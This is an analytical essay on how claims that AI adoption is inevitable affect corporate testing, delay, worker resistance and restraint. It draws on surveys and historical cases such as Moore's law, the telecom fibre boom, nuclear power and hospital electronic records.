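Directors who believe that AI adoption is inevitable can have a logical reason to test less, because the value of a test depends on which decisions it can change. Suppose an insurer is preparing to launch an AI claims system, and there is a 30% chance that the system has a fault that would leave the insurer $3 million worse off than if it had never bought it. A test costing $500,000 would reveal the fault. If the directors are willing to cancel, the test prevents an average loss of $900,000, which is more than it costs. If they will launch regardless of the result, and could repair only a third of such faults in time, it prevents an average loss of only $300,000 and seems not to be worth buying. Their arithmetic is correct, but they have assumed that the insurer cannot cancel.

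Companies can also bypass internal review to meet deadlines that have nothing to do with beliefs about the future of AI, such as the end of a supplier's discount or of an old software contract. EY found that 47% of companies had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, but this finding does not show who set the deadline or why. A board might have chosen the date because it expected rivals to launch in the spring, in which case both the deadline and that belief would have led to the bypass.

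Firms may also check too little because they don't know how. When EY asked executives to match five AI risks with the right controls, only 12% succeeded, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. Everson and colleagues cite research showing that independent hospitals evaluated AI less than hospitals in larger systems did. Only 16% of independent hospitals used generative AI in 2024, compared with 39% of those in larger systems, so a shortage of money or expertise seems a more likely reason for their weaker evaluation than a rush to keep up.

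Some consultants do blame fear of falling behind. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that Grant Thornton found 79% of business leaders had no fully developed and implemented AI strategy, and attributed this to many organisations worrying about being left behind. But a firm could equally lack a strategy because it is short of time or doesn't know how to write one. People at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly blamed competition with particular rivals, which is different from believing that AI will spread whatever anyone decides.

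No published study appears to isolate how the belief that AI adoption is inevitable affects internal review. Researchers could look for this effect in a firm's project records. Suppose an insurer's reviewers spent 12 weeks testing an AI tool that sorts invoices, but only five weeks testing a riskier claims system that the directors thought every insurer would soon have. If the same people did both reviews under equally tight deadlines, neither time pressure nor lack of skill would explain the difference. The directors might have expected the claims system to earn more. But if the minutes showed that they had ruled out cancelling it before testing began, their belief that they had no choice would be a likelier explanation.

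## When the claim delays adoption or provokes resistance

People who call AI adoption inevitable often add that the technology is improving fast. A company that believes them has a reason to hurry, because its rivals will soon have AI, but also a reason to wait, because today's AI will soon be out of date. In his 1976 essay *On technological expectations*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that economists had neglected how much a firm's view of future innovation affects its decision to adopt. A firm may turn down a profitable machine because it expects a better one, even though the decision looks irrational to anyone who assumes that machines won't change.

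### Waiting for a better version

Suppose an insurer can buy a claims system today for $2 million and save $1.2 million a year. It expects next year's version to cost $1.4 million and save $1.6 million a year. Over four years, ignoring interest, its choices are:

| Choice | Savings | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy today's version and keep it | $4.8 million | $2.0 million | $2.8 million |
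| Wait a year and buy the better version | $4.8 million | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Buy today's version and replace it after a year | $6.0 million | $3.4 million | $2.6 million |

With the expected improvement, the insurer earns $600,000 more by waiting than by buying now. Without it, the insurer would buy now, because waiting a year for the same system at the same price would earn only $1.6 million. If the improvement is uncertain, the insurer should wait only if it thinks the chance of improvement is above two in three. A speaker who raises the insurer's confidence in the improvement from 50% to 90% would therefore persuade it to wait.

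The cost of falling behind can reverse this answer. If rivals with AI would take customers worth $1 million in profit during the year of waiting, waiting would earn only $2.4 million, and the insurer should buy now. A speech about AI's unstoppable progress may raise both the improvement the insurer expects and the losses it fears, so it could either hasten or delay the purchase. If the rivals are also waiting for the better version, the insurer loses no customers by waiting, and the whole industry may delay adoption.

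The argument for delay is weaker when the supplier improves the product at no extra charge, as often happens with software subscriptions. If the insurer got next year's version free, buying now would earn $4 million. But a firm that has to rebuild its databases and retrain its staff around one version can't upgrade so cheaply.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) reviews several economic models that reach similar conclusions. In one by Balcer and Lippman, announcing a new discovery can delay adoption of the technology already on sale. Farzin and colleagues show that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a more valuable technology than an ordinary profit calculation would require. Thijssen and colleagues find that a firm should wait for more evidence when useful news arrives more often, and useful news about AI arrives often. In a model by Mariotti, the first adopter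 reveals how good the technology is, so every firm would rather another went first, and possibly none ever does.

Rivalry can instead speed up adoption. Hoppe explains that a firm may adopt early to pre-empt its competitors if the first adopter gains an advantage. Claims that AI adoption is inevitable should therefore speed up adoption most where there is an advantage to being first and the product is nearly finished, and least where the product is still changing and latecomers can buy something better.

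There is some evidence that firms do wait. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. Hoppe also describes the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, but by 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of American steel capacity. Doraszelski suggests that firms may have been waiting for engineers to improve the technology enough. Both cases predate generative AI, which costs a firm far less to try than a furnace, so delays are probably shorter now.

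### What managers do when they hear about job losses

Executives who predict that AI will spread often also predict that it will replace workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has said that companies could automate all white-collar work within 18 months. A board may see such a forecast as a chance to cut costs, while the managers who have to introduce the system may conclude that they will lose their teams.

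Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how managers respond to this kind of news. In November 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and analysed the answers of 1,863. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long:

- The productivity video reported, for example, that programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56% faster. It ended by telling managers that adopting AI today could put their organisations at the forefront of competitiveness.
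- The job-loss video included a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of white-collar jobs in America. It ended by warning that adopting AI today could displace roles in the manager's own team.
- The control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

The managers then rated how likely they were to introduce, expand, slow down or halt AI in their teams, and whether they would argue for more or less of it. The job-loss video reduced intended adoption by 0.40 standard deviations and advocacy by 0.44. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the estimates rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

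The productivity video may have done little because most managers already agreed with it. Before watching it, more than 70% felt positive about AI, and about 70% expected their teams to use more of it over the next year. The video did raise advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams did not use AI every day.

The job-loss video reduced both the amount of AI that managers wanted and the number of staff they planned to employ, the latter by 0.2 standard deviations. If they had concluded only that AI can replace people, they should have wanted more AI and fewer staff. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the news may have made managers more uncertain in general.

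These results give executives who want their managers to cooperate a reason not to pair claims of inevitability with predictions of job losses. The effect on adoption plans was similar across most kinds of managers and firms, though it was larger among managers who had been planning to hire. But the experiment measured intentions minutes after managers watched a video that strongly implied AI would harm their staff. Some may have given the answer that seemed decent, and the effect may have faded before they next had to choose a system.

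Merritt and colleagues also did not test the effect of calling AI inevitable. Both the productivity video and the job-loss video presented AI's advance as continuing, but neither included the message that managers' own choices would make no difference. Adding that message could weaken the retreat, because a manager who thinks the jobs will go anyway has less reason to resist. It could also strengthen the retreat if she decides to protect her team for as long as she can. The laboratory work on reactance suggests that the effect depends on whether she thinks she can still escape the outcome.

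Managers may also resist AI to protect themselves. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarises a 2026 working paper by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang about technologies that help a firm but weaken the person who has to approve them. A procurement manager might delay a tool that cuts costs because it would move her decisions to a central team. The result can be "symbolic adoption", in which staff praise the technology and carry on as before. Narayandas and Zhang offer a framework and do not measure how common this is. Something similar happened with an older technology in football factories in Pakistan, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it, according to research by Atkin and colleagues cited by Merritt and colleagues.

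Symbolic adoption would slow real use of AI without weakening the claim that everyone is adopting it, because a firm can announce a system that its staff ignore.

### Employees who avoid or undermine AI

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that employees are resisting AI, but the most alarming figures come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. WalkMe, whose software guides staff through other software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries for *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026). The polling company Gallup asked American employees why they did not use AI that their organisation had made available. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,986 employees in July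 2025.

| Who | What they said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use generative AI at work | They have sabotaged their employer's AI strategy, which could mean refusing to use AI, choosing tools the firm had not approved or putting its information into public ones | 29% (44% of Gen Z) | Writer |
| Workers at firms with 1,000 or more employees | They bypassed AI tools and did a task manually at least once in the past 30 days | 54% | WalkMe |
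| The same survey | They have not used AI at all | 33% | WalkMe |
| Non-users whose organisation provides AI | They prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | Gallup |
| The same group | They are ethically opposed to AI | 43% | Gallup |
| Employees | They could use AI but don't, because their co-workers don't | 37% | Gartner |

Writer's definition of sabotage includes using unapproved AI tools, which can look more like enthusiasm for AI than resistance to it, as when an employee pays for a better chatbot than the one her employer provides. In Writer's 2025 survey, the share admitting to sabotage was 31%. TechRepublic described these people as refusing to use AI tools or outputs, but Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reported that only about one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused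 to use AI. The overall share admitting to sabotage did not rise in 2026, though it rose from 41% to 44% among Gen Z.

Fear of losing a job explains only part of this behaviour. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage, or about 9% of all the employees surveyed, gave that reason. Nearly as many cited security risks (28%), a loss of creativity or value (26%) or their company's poor AI strategy (26%).

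WalkMe's 54% is also easy to misread because it counts anyone who bypassed AI at least once in a month, even an employee who used it a hundred times and wrote one email by hand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, left out the words "at least once", added the 33% who had not used AI, and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or actively rejecting it. The article also made an inevitability claim, that neither resistance nor anxiety "will slow down what's coming".

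Gallup's figures are more useful because they separate people's reasons for not using AI. Many non-users like the way they work now. Better tools might change their minds, but would be unlikely to remove an ethical objection. These percentages are shares of non-users, not of all employees.

Gartner blames the low value companies get from AI on executives who rush it into use, not on resistant staff, as executives commonly do. It reports that 65% of employees are excited about using AI at work. If executives rush because they think adoption is inevitable, the claim may speed up the purchase but reduce what the firm gets from it. Gartner also advises companies on such projects, so it benefits from this diagnosis. Still, employees seem to imitate one another as firms do, given the 37% who hold back because of their co-workers, so a bad launch could leave a whole department without users.

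Threats can make employees comply without making AI useful. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Such pressure may lead people to pretend they know about AI. WalkMe found that 28.3% of employees had done so in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025, apparently as people become more familiar with the tools.

In *The Jersey Pump Principle* (Dressel, 2026), the head of a corporate history agency argues that workers can stall AI if they see nothing in it for themselves. His main example is New Jersey, which has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, partly to protect jobs. This shows that organised opposition can hold back a working technology for more than 75 years. But New Jersey is now the only state with such a ban, so one successful refusal may have little effect elsewhere. The opposition also needed a law to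 succeed, and employees can achieve much less by quietly ignoring a chatbot.

None of these surveys asked whether employees had heard that AI was inevitable, so they cannot show that the claim provoked the resistance. They may also lead managers to overestimate that resistance. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance*, registered an experiment with up to 4,000 German firms to test this possibility. They planned to ask managers how well workers in their sector accept AI, tell a random half of the managers the measured share of workers who accept it, and see whether those managers then expected to adopt more AI. If managers underestimate workers' acceptance, stories about sabotage could delay AI projects that most staff would have welcomed.

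### The argument that companies are too slow

Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors and advises boards on AI, argues in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026) that large companies are adopting AI too slowly. He was writing in September, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI and the heads of other laboratories had endorsed the idea, and he replied that companies outside the laboratories need to speed up. He attributes the slow adoption to a shortage of skilled people, caution and executives' wish to protect themselves, and warns that cautious firms have competitors "that won't wait".

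If McManus is right, inevitability claims have had a limited effect on what large companies do. In a survey he cites, 65% of public company directors ranked AI as the top issue on their boards' agendas, yet he reports that only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their boards oversee it. A company can oversee AI without disclosing it, but the gap suggests that many boards discuss AI before they organise to oversee it. The claim may therefore reach directors but have less influence on the managers and employees who have to act on it.

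Adoption might have been even slower without the claim, so slow adoption doesn't show that the claim has no effect. McManus's judgement also depends on how much adoption would be best, and the evidence on returns is too mixed to settle that. Some of the firms he considers slow may be testing AI properly.

McManus's warning also conflicts with a literal claim of inevitability, because he would not need to urge companies to adopt AI if they were going to do so anyway. He makes the weaker and more plausible claim that companies can refuse but will suffer for it. A board can check that claim by asking which customers the company would lose, to whom, and how soon.

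### From disappointment to abandonment

Exaggerated forecasts can lead a firm to give up a useful product. Suppose an AI system costs an insurer $300,000 a year and saves $400,000. An insurer that expected modest savings would keep it and gain $100,000 a year. Another insurer, expecting to save $2 million, hires a support team for $600,000 a year. It loses $500,000 a year and may cancel the system, even though a smaller project without that team would have been profitable. Its finance director may also trust the next supplier less, even if that supplier's forecast is accurate.

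The timing of returns makes this more likely. If performance dips before it improves, as in the J-curve, a firm that expected quick gains will be most disappointed just before the benefits arrive. But a project that will never produce a return can show the same dip, so quitting early is sometimes right.

Disappointment is common. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 48% of executives called AI adoption at their company a massive disappointment, up from 34% a year earlier, although 97% of executives said AI had been beneficial. Gartner (2026) found that 45% of managers thought AI had improved their team's work as much as they had expected. Angelo repeats an MIT report's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and attributes the failures to a learning gap between tools and organisations. None of these figures measures how many projects were cancelled.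 Disappointed executives may keep paying for AI, and an inexpensive pilot that fails may still have been useful because it showed the firm what not to buy.

A company can also respond by repairing the project, as Ford did. McManus describes how the carmaker installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems fell short. Ford kept the AI but gave up on replacing its engineers with it, and rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and mentor younger staff. It has since returned to the top of J.D. Power's vehicle quality rankings.

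So far, disappointment has not produced a general retreat from AI. In February 2026, 41% of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, three points more than in the previous quarter, and the share rose another six points in the second quarter. These are net changes, so a six-point rise could combine an eight-point gain from organisations that adopted AI with a two-point loss from organisations that gave it up. To measure abandonment, a survey would have to return to the same organisations and ask what they have stopped using, and why.

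## What happened to earlier technologies said to be inevitable

Companies have used generative AI for only a few years, too short a time to show whether forecasts of universal adoption helped bring it about. Older technologies have a longer record. People have described denser microchips, internet cables, nuclear power, blockchain and electronic medical records as the certain future of an industry, and the five turned out very differently.

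### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. He reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them but also raises the chance that a random flaw will ruin the chip, so at any given time there is a number of components that makes each one cheapest. Moore calculated from five data points that this number was doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975, and he was about right.

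*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that "Moore's law" is a series of different forecasts. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to about two. Journalists later settled on 18 months, and Mollick measured 26 months for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies complexity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every 26 months by about 25. These changes make the forecast easier to fulfil than its reputation suggests.

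Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecast in 1975. By the mid-1980s, people in the industry equated its pace of development with Moore's law, and Mollick attributes much of the change to Japanese competition. Before that, if the few American firms making a chip ran into trouble, the whole generation of chips arrived late. Most of them ran late again with the 64K memory chip because they were trying ambitious new methods. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier, which let them expand production and cut prices before most of the American firms had a 64K chip to sell. After that, a firm could lose its market by falling behind the expected pace or by delaying a product to leap ahead.

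*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) gives Moore a more deliberate role. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international roadmaps, which set the direction and timing of future advances. Lécuyer and Mollick disagree about how seriously Moore took his forecast at first, and Mollick relies partly on Moore's own, perhaps modest, recollections. But Moore agreed that the law eventually influenced the industry's progress. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him calling it something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

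The chip industry's shared timetable is the best-documented case of a self-fulfilling forecast working through strategic complementarity. An equipment maker gains from finishing a new machine by a certain date only if chipmakers are ready to use it then, and chipmakers can't be ready without the machine. If they all believe the same timetable, each can prepare for that date expecting the others to be ready. Many of the people involved knew this, so they were more like Biggs's British drivers, who keep left because others do, than Merton's panicking depositors.

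Belief in Moore's law did not overcome every obstacle, though. Moore's 1975 forecast assumed that a new kind of memory chip would soon reach the market. That chip failed because background radiation disturbed it, and chips turned out less complex than he had predicted. According to HPCwire, the final international roadmap predicted that shrinking transistors in the traditional way would stop making economic sense in 2021. The experts involved still insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time, which required either another way of adding transistors or another change to the law's definition.

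Moore's law was also about what chipmakers would produce, not what their customers would do with it. An insurer in 1985 could be certain that computers would keep improving and still have no reason to buy one that year.

### Internet traffic and the fibre boom

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T during the boom, traced the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, by way of another company's white paper. He added a few days later that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not demand across the whole internet.

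Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published a correction in October 1998, while the boom was still under way. Traffic had doubled every three or four months only during 1995 and 1996, and otherwise it doubled about once a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko showed that anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. American internet backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Each of 500 million users would then have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second.

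Promoters made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all communications. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of American long-distance bandwidth, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Voice calls and private data lines used 45% each. If internet traffic doubled each year while private-line traffic grew by 40% and voice by 10%, total demand would quadruple in four years. That is roughly what happened between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and engineers increased the amount each fibre could carry a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

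Most of the glut came from better equipment, so the usual explanation that companies simply laid too much cable is incomplete. Five times the fibre for four times the demand would not have been a disaster. Promoters gave the technology's rapid progress as a reason to build, but that progress made what they had built much less valuable.

By January 2002 an estimated 95% of the new fibre was unused, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Many companies had spent $1 million a mile or more on city networks and run out of money before they could connect customers a few yards away. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* counts more than 60 bankruptcies in the sector by 2002. The Seattle Times blames easy money and deregulation as well as the forecasts.

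Unlike the evidence on AI, the evidence from this episode includes testimony that an exaggerated forecast weakened internal review. In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed during the boom, and posted a *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Veterans of large networks had been convinced by the late 1990s that the claim about traffic growth was false, but they had kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to colleagues. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that reporting slower growth would make people suspect the company of losing market share. Odlyzko also concluded that the story helped people win internal fights over money, because if the internet was growing that fast, nobody needed to examine expansion plans closely.

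Odlyzko had seen this himself at AT&T, where managers of the internet service had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting in late 2000, he convinced them that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was doubling, not shrinking by more than half as they had thought. Many of the managers seemed disappointed, partly because saying they were losing ground had helped them get resources from head office. Odlyzko, who had argued against the claim, collected these memories a decade later, but they describe people who used a forecast to avoid scrutiny even though some of them didn't believe it.

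The forecast did not bring about the growth it predicted. Jack Grubman, a prominent telecoms analyst, had argued that "Capacity actually creates demand in this business". If so, traffic should have surged wherever companies added capacity. Odlyzko had data from a Swiss academic network whose link to the United States was badly congested in 1998. When its operators tripled the capacity, traffic rose briefly and then returned to roughly doubling each year. Larger expansions in 2000 produced no lasting surge either. This is evidence against Grubman's claim, though it comes from only one academic network.

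Belief in the forecast did attract more builders, but each new network lowered the prices that the others could charge, which is the reverse of strategic complementarity. Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable, had reasonably assumed that demand would double each year. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 email discussion, Odlyzko says that competitors inspired by the myth of faster growth then entered the market in large numbers, and that this did much to ruin the company. A firm that forecasts correctly can therefore still be harmed by rivals who believe a false forecast.

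Customers who waited to sign contracts for fiber-optic lines did well. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for one kind of line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. A company that signed in 1999 because it feared a shortage paid more than six times as much as one that signed at the 2001 price.

Companies may never have used much of the fibre laid during the boom, though people sometimes defend the boom by saying that the world eventually did. Communications of the ACM reported around 2013 that sales of unlit fibre were picking up, but that much of the old capacity was still unused and nobody knew how much. Odlyzko's impression in 2023 was that companies left much of it unlit because better fibre came on the market. They did reuse some of the empty pipes, since builders had often buried four and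 filled only one. Odlyzko asked for better data, so this is an informed guess.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". But *The Failed Promise of Nuclear Power* explains that electricity companies could already meet demand at falling prices by building larger fossil-fuel plants, so they "had no good economic reason to invest heavily" in an unproven technology. Because the companies were reluctant to invest, many members of Congress and some of the Commission's members demanded government action. Thomas Murray, a commissioner, warned that without it the country might lose "the greatest opportunity ever given to man".

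Government money helped start the orders. In 1962, when reactors were running over budget and coal was cheap, the Commission offered a new round of support, and utilities in Connecticut and Los Angeles responded with plans for three plants. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* also describes how cautious utility executives grew bold. American generating capacity more than quadrupled between 1955 and 1975, and the industry ordered coal and nuclear plants of unprecedented size.

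Orders for nuclear reactors surged in 1966. Resources' *Nuclear Reactions* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generated about 75% of its electricity from coal, ordered two that year after a detailed comparison with coal-fired plants. At least this buyer, then, did not act on slogans alone, although its comparison could still have relied on optimistic cost estimates.

Official forecasts rose as orders rose. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* observed that the top of each old range tended to become the bottom of the next. In May 1967 the Commission expected between 120,000 and 170,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. The United States had only 98,000 megawatts in 2000, less than the low end of the forecast for 1980. A later government forecast predicted 1,200,000 megawatts by 2000, about twelve times the actual figure, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.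 The upward revisions resemble the last step in the hypothesis about AI, in which people treat adoption as evidence for a stronger claim. It is harder to show that the new forecasts then produced more orders, because utilities were also responding to fast-growing demand.

That growth stopped. Reactors were especially vulnerable because they were expensive and took years to build, so a utility had to predict demand long before it could sell any power. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a popular explanation for the industry's decline, and 61 afterwards. Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies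 Development* puts total cancellations at about 120.

Nuclear power had some success in the United States, where 86 plants supplied about 14% of the country's electricity in the mid-1980s. Public support and confident forecasts probably led utilities to build more reactors, and sooner, than they otherwise would have. But the belief that reactors would be cheap did not lower their cost, and a utility gained little from its neighbours' reactors beyond whatever the builders learned. Without larger gains from each other's adoption, the forecast could not sustain itself once costs rose and demand slowed.

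### Blockchain and the metaverse

In 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain platform for tracking containers and their paperwork. A blockchain is a record that several parties keep jointly, so that none of them controls it. Major rivals of Maersk joined TradeLens the next year. In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced they would close it. They said the platform worked, but that the industry had not collaborated fully enough to make it commercially viable.

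Shipping companies would all have gained if everyone had used TradeLens, so a widely believed forecast of its adoption could in principle have led enough of them to use it that the rest followed. Announcements and well-known members were apparently not enough. Companies can join a platform at little cost and then wait to see whether others use it. Rivals also had a reason to hesitate because Maersk, a sponsor of TradeLens, competed with them.

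Companies moved into and out of the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, even faster. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Disney set up a metaverse team a few months later and closed it in early 2023. The gains in reputation that Wang found for fashionable technologies could explain why companies made announcements so quickly, but nobody has measured how much of the activity came from belief in the forecast, from a wish to impress investors, and from low-cost experiments that disappointed.

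### Electronic records in American hospitals

In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal that most Americans would have electronic health records within ten years. A goal is weaker than a claim of inevitability, because it implies that someone has to act. Congress acted in 2009 by passing the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals that used electronic records and later reduced Medicare payments to those that did not.

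Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated the effect of the payments by comparing hospitals that qualified for them with hospitals that didn't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption of electronic health records among qualifying hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the others, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Both groups heard the same talk about the digital future of medicine, so talk alone cannot explain why the annual rise increased by about eight points more among qualifying hospitals. The two groups also differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap, such as how much their patients' records matter to other hospitals.

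Lin (2023), in *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, found that adoption by some hospitals made it more attractive to others, even after accounting for the local conditions that neighbouring hospitals share. In a model where hospitals also choose when to adopt, Lin found that choosing the dominant local supplier could raise a hospital's profits.

Subsidies and complementarity strengthen each other, because each hospital that adopts for the money encourages others to follow. A government can therefore use subsidies to start a process that continues partly on its own, whereas a prediction of adoption has an effect only if people believe it.

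Hospitals adopted electronic records faster than they benefited from them. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) found that the records at first raised hospitals' costs. Costs fell after three years where hospitals had access to the other resources needed to use the technology well, but in unfavourable conditions they were still higher after six. Hospitals were also slow to exchange records, one of the main ways they could benefit from each other's systems. *Technology, Incentives, or Both?* (Lin, Everson and Adler-Milstein, 2018) found that hospitals sent a summary of care electronically for fewer than half of the patients who moved to another provider. A forecast of near-universal adoption could therefore come true without most of the improvement that had justified adoption.

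### What separates the cases

| Case | Did the technology keep improving? | Did adopters gain from others' adoption? | Could firms reverse their spending? | Did government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Yes, for decades | Yes, chipmakers and suppliers needed a common pace | Hardly, but each generation was a new decision | In part, notably in Japan |
| Fibre | Yes, fast enough to create a glut | No, rival networks cut prices | No | Mainly helped by deregulating |
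| Nuclear power | Yes, but costs overran | Little | Only by cancelling, often at a loss | Yes |
| TradeLens | It worked, according to its owners | Yes, if nearly everyone used it | Mostly | No |
| Hospital records | Gradually | Yes | With difficulty | Yes |

None of these features guaranteed success. Fibre improved greatly, but its builders went bankrupt. TradeLens offered gains from common adoption, but too few companies adopted it. Nuclear power had generous public support and still fell short of its forecasts. Moore's law and hospital records, the two forecasts that came closest to sustaining themselves, both offered real gains from common adoption and had something to enforce the pace. Competition did this for Moore's law, and government money did it for hospital records. This combination may have mattered, but five cases that differ in several ways are too few to establish that.

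Being able to reverse an investment affected how much a company lost by being wrong more than how likely it was to be wrong. Disney could close a team quickly, but a telecoms company could not recover the money it had spent on laying cable. AI deployment includes both kinds of spending.

The fibre boom also shows how a firm can make a bad decision based on a correct forecast about a technology. People who said in 1998 that the internet would spread everywhere were right, but companies that concluded they had to build networks immediately, at any price, often went bankrupt. The companies building data centres for AI today resemble those network builders much more than an ordinary insurer does. The insurer is more like a customer who could buy the same line two years later for less than a sixth of the price, if it could do without the line until then.

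### Why famous examples mislead

People who argue that AI adoption is inevitable often point to technologies that once had doubters and are now everywhere. These examples leave out technologies that had just as many believers and disappeared. Suppose experts called 50 technologies inevitable and ten of them spread. If people later remember nine of the ten successes but only five of the 40 failures, 64% of the predictions they remember will have come true, compared with 20% of all 50.

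Moore's law offers a small example of the same problem. Moore's 1975 graph showed no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that he had found it difficult to identify any products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. The omission made sense because he wanted to show that limit. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, published the same graph in *Science* with a label that suggested it covered circuits in general. Readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth. Mollick points out that the missing chips would have fallen below the line, and thinks Noyce's articles did much to create the belief that the law had always been accurate.

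Hindsight adds to the distortion, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was harder to dismiss in 1998 than it is now. An investor had to weigh the word of the US Department of Commerce against that of two researchers at AT&T, and the claim had been roughly true three years earlier. Hindsight makes successes look more predictable too. If the Japanese firms had also been late with the 64K chip, Moore's law might now be an obscure forecast that failed in the early 1980s.

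People remember failed predictions as well as successful ones. Strauss's prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" is famous because it was so wrong, and critics of AI can choose their examples as selectively as its promoters do. The predictions most likely to be forgotten are dull ones about products that spread moderately in a few industries. Neither critics nor promoters have much reason to cite such products, but many AI systems may turn out like them.

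Five cases chosen for their differences cannot give a success rate either. To estimate one, researchers would have to collect forecasts from a fixed set of old magazines or conference programmes before looking up what happened. To study whether the claims affected adoption, they would also need comparable technologies that nobody had called inevitable. If 30% of the technologies called inevitable spread and only 10% of the others did, the claims might have helped, or forecasters might have been good at spotting useful technologies.

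## What the claim means for firms that want to hold back

A firm with doubts about an AI system may hear that holding back would achieve nothing, because someone else will deploy it anyway. People who say this often accept that the system could do harm, but deny that the firm can prevent it. If they are right, a firm that voluntarily delays, limits or forgoes a deployment loses money and helps nobody.

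### "If we don't deploy it, someone else will"

The argument needs three premises:

1. If the firm holds back, a rival is certain to deploy a similar system.
2. The rival will do so just as soon and cause at least as much harm.
3. The firm's restraint will not change what anyone else does.

Speakers usually state only the first premise, but the conclusion can fail if any premise is false. Suppose a software company could sell insurers a claims system that would wrongly refuse 2,000 claims a year, or 6,000 over three years. If the company holds back, there is a 70% chance that a rival will sell an equally faulty system, but the rival needs a year to build it. The rival's system would then wrongly refuse 4,000 claims in the remaining two years, which at a 70% chance averages 2,800. By holding back, the company prevents 3,200 wrong refusals on average, more than half of the total, even though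 a rival will probably replace it.

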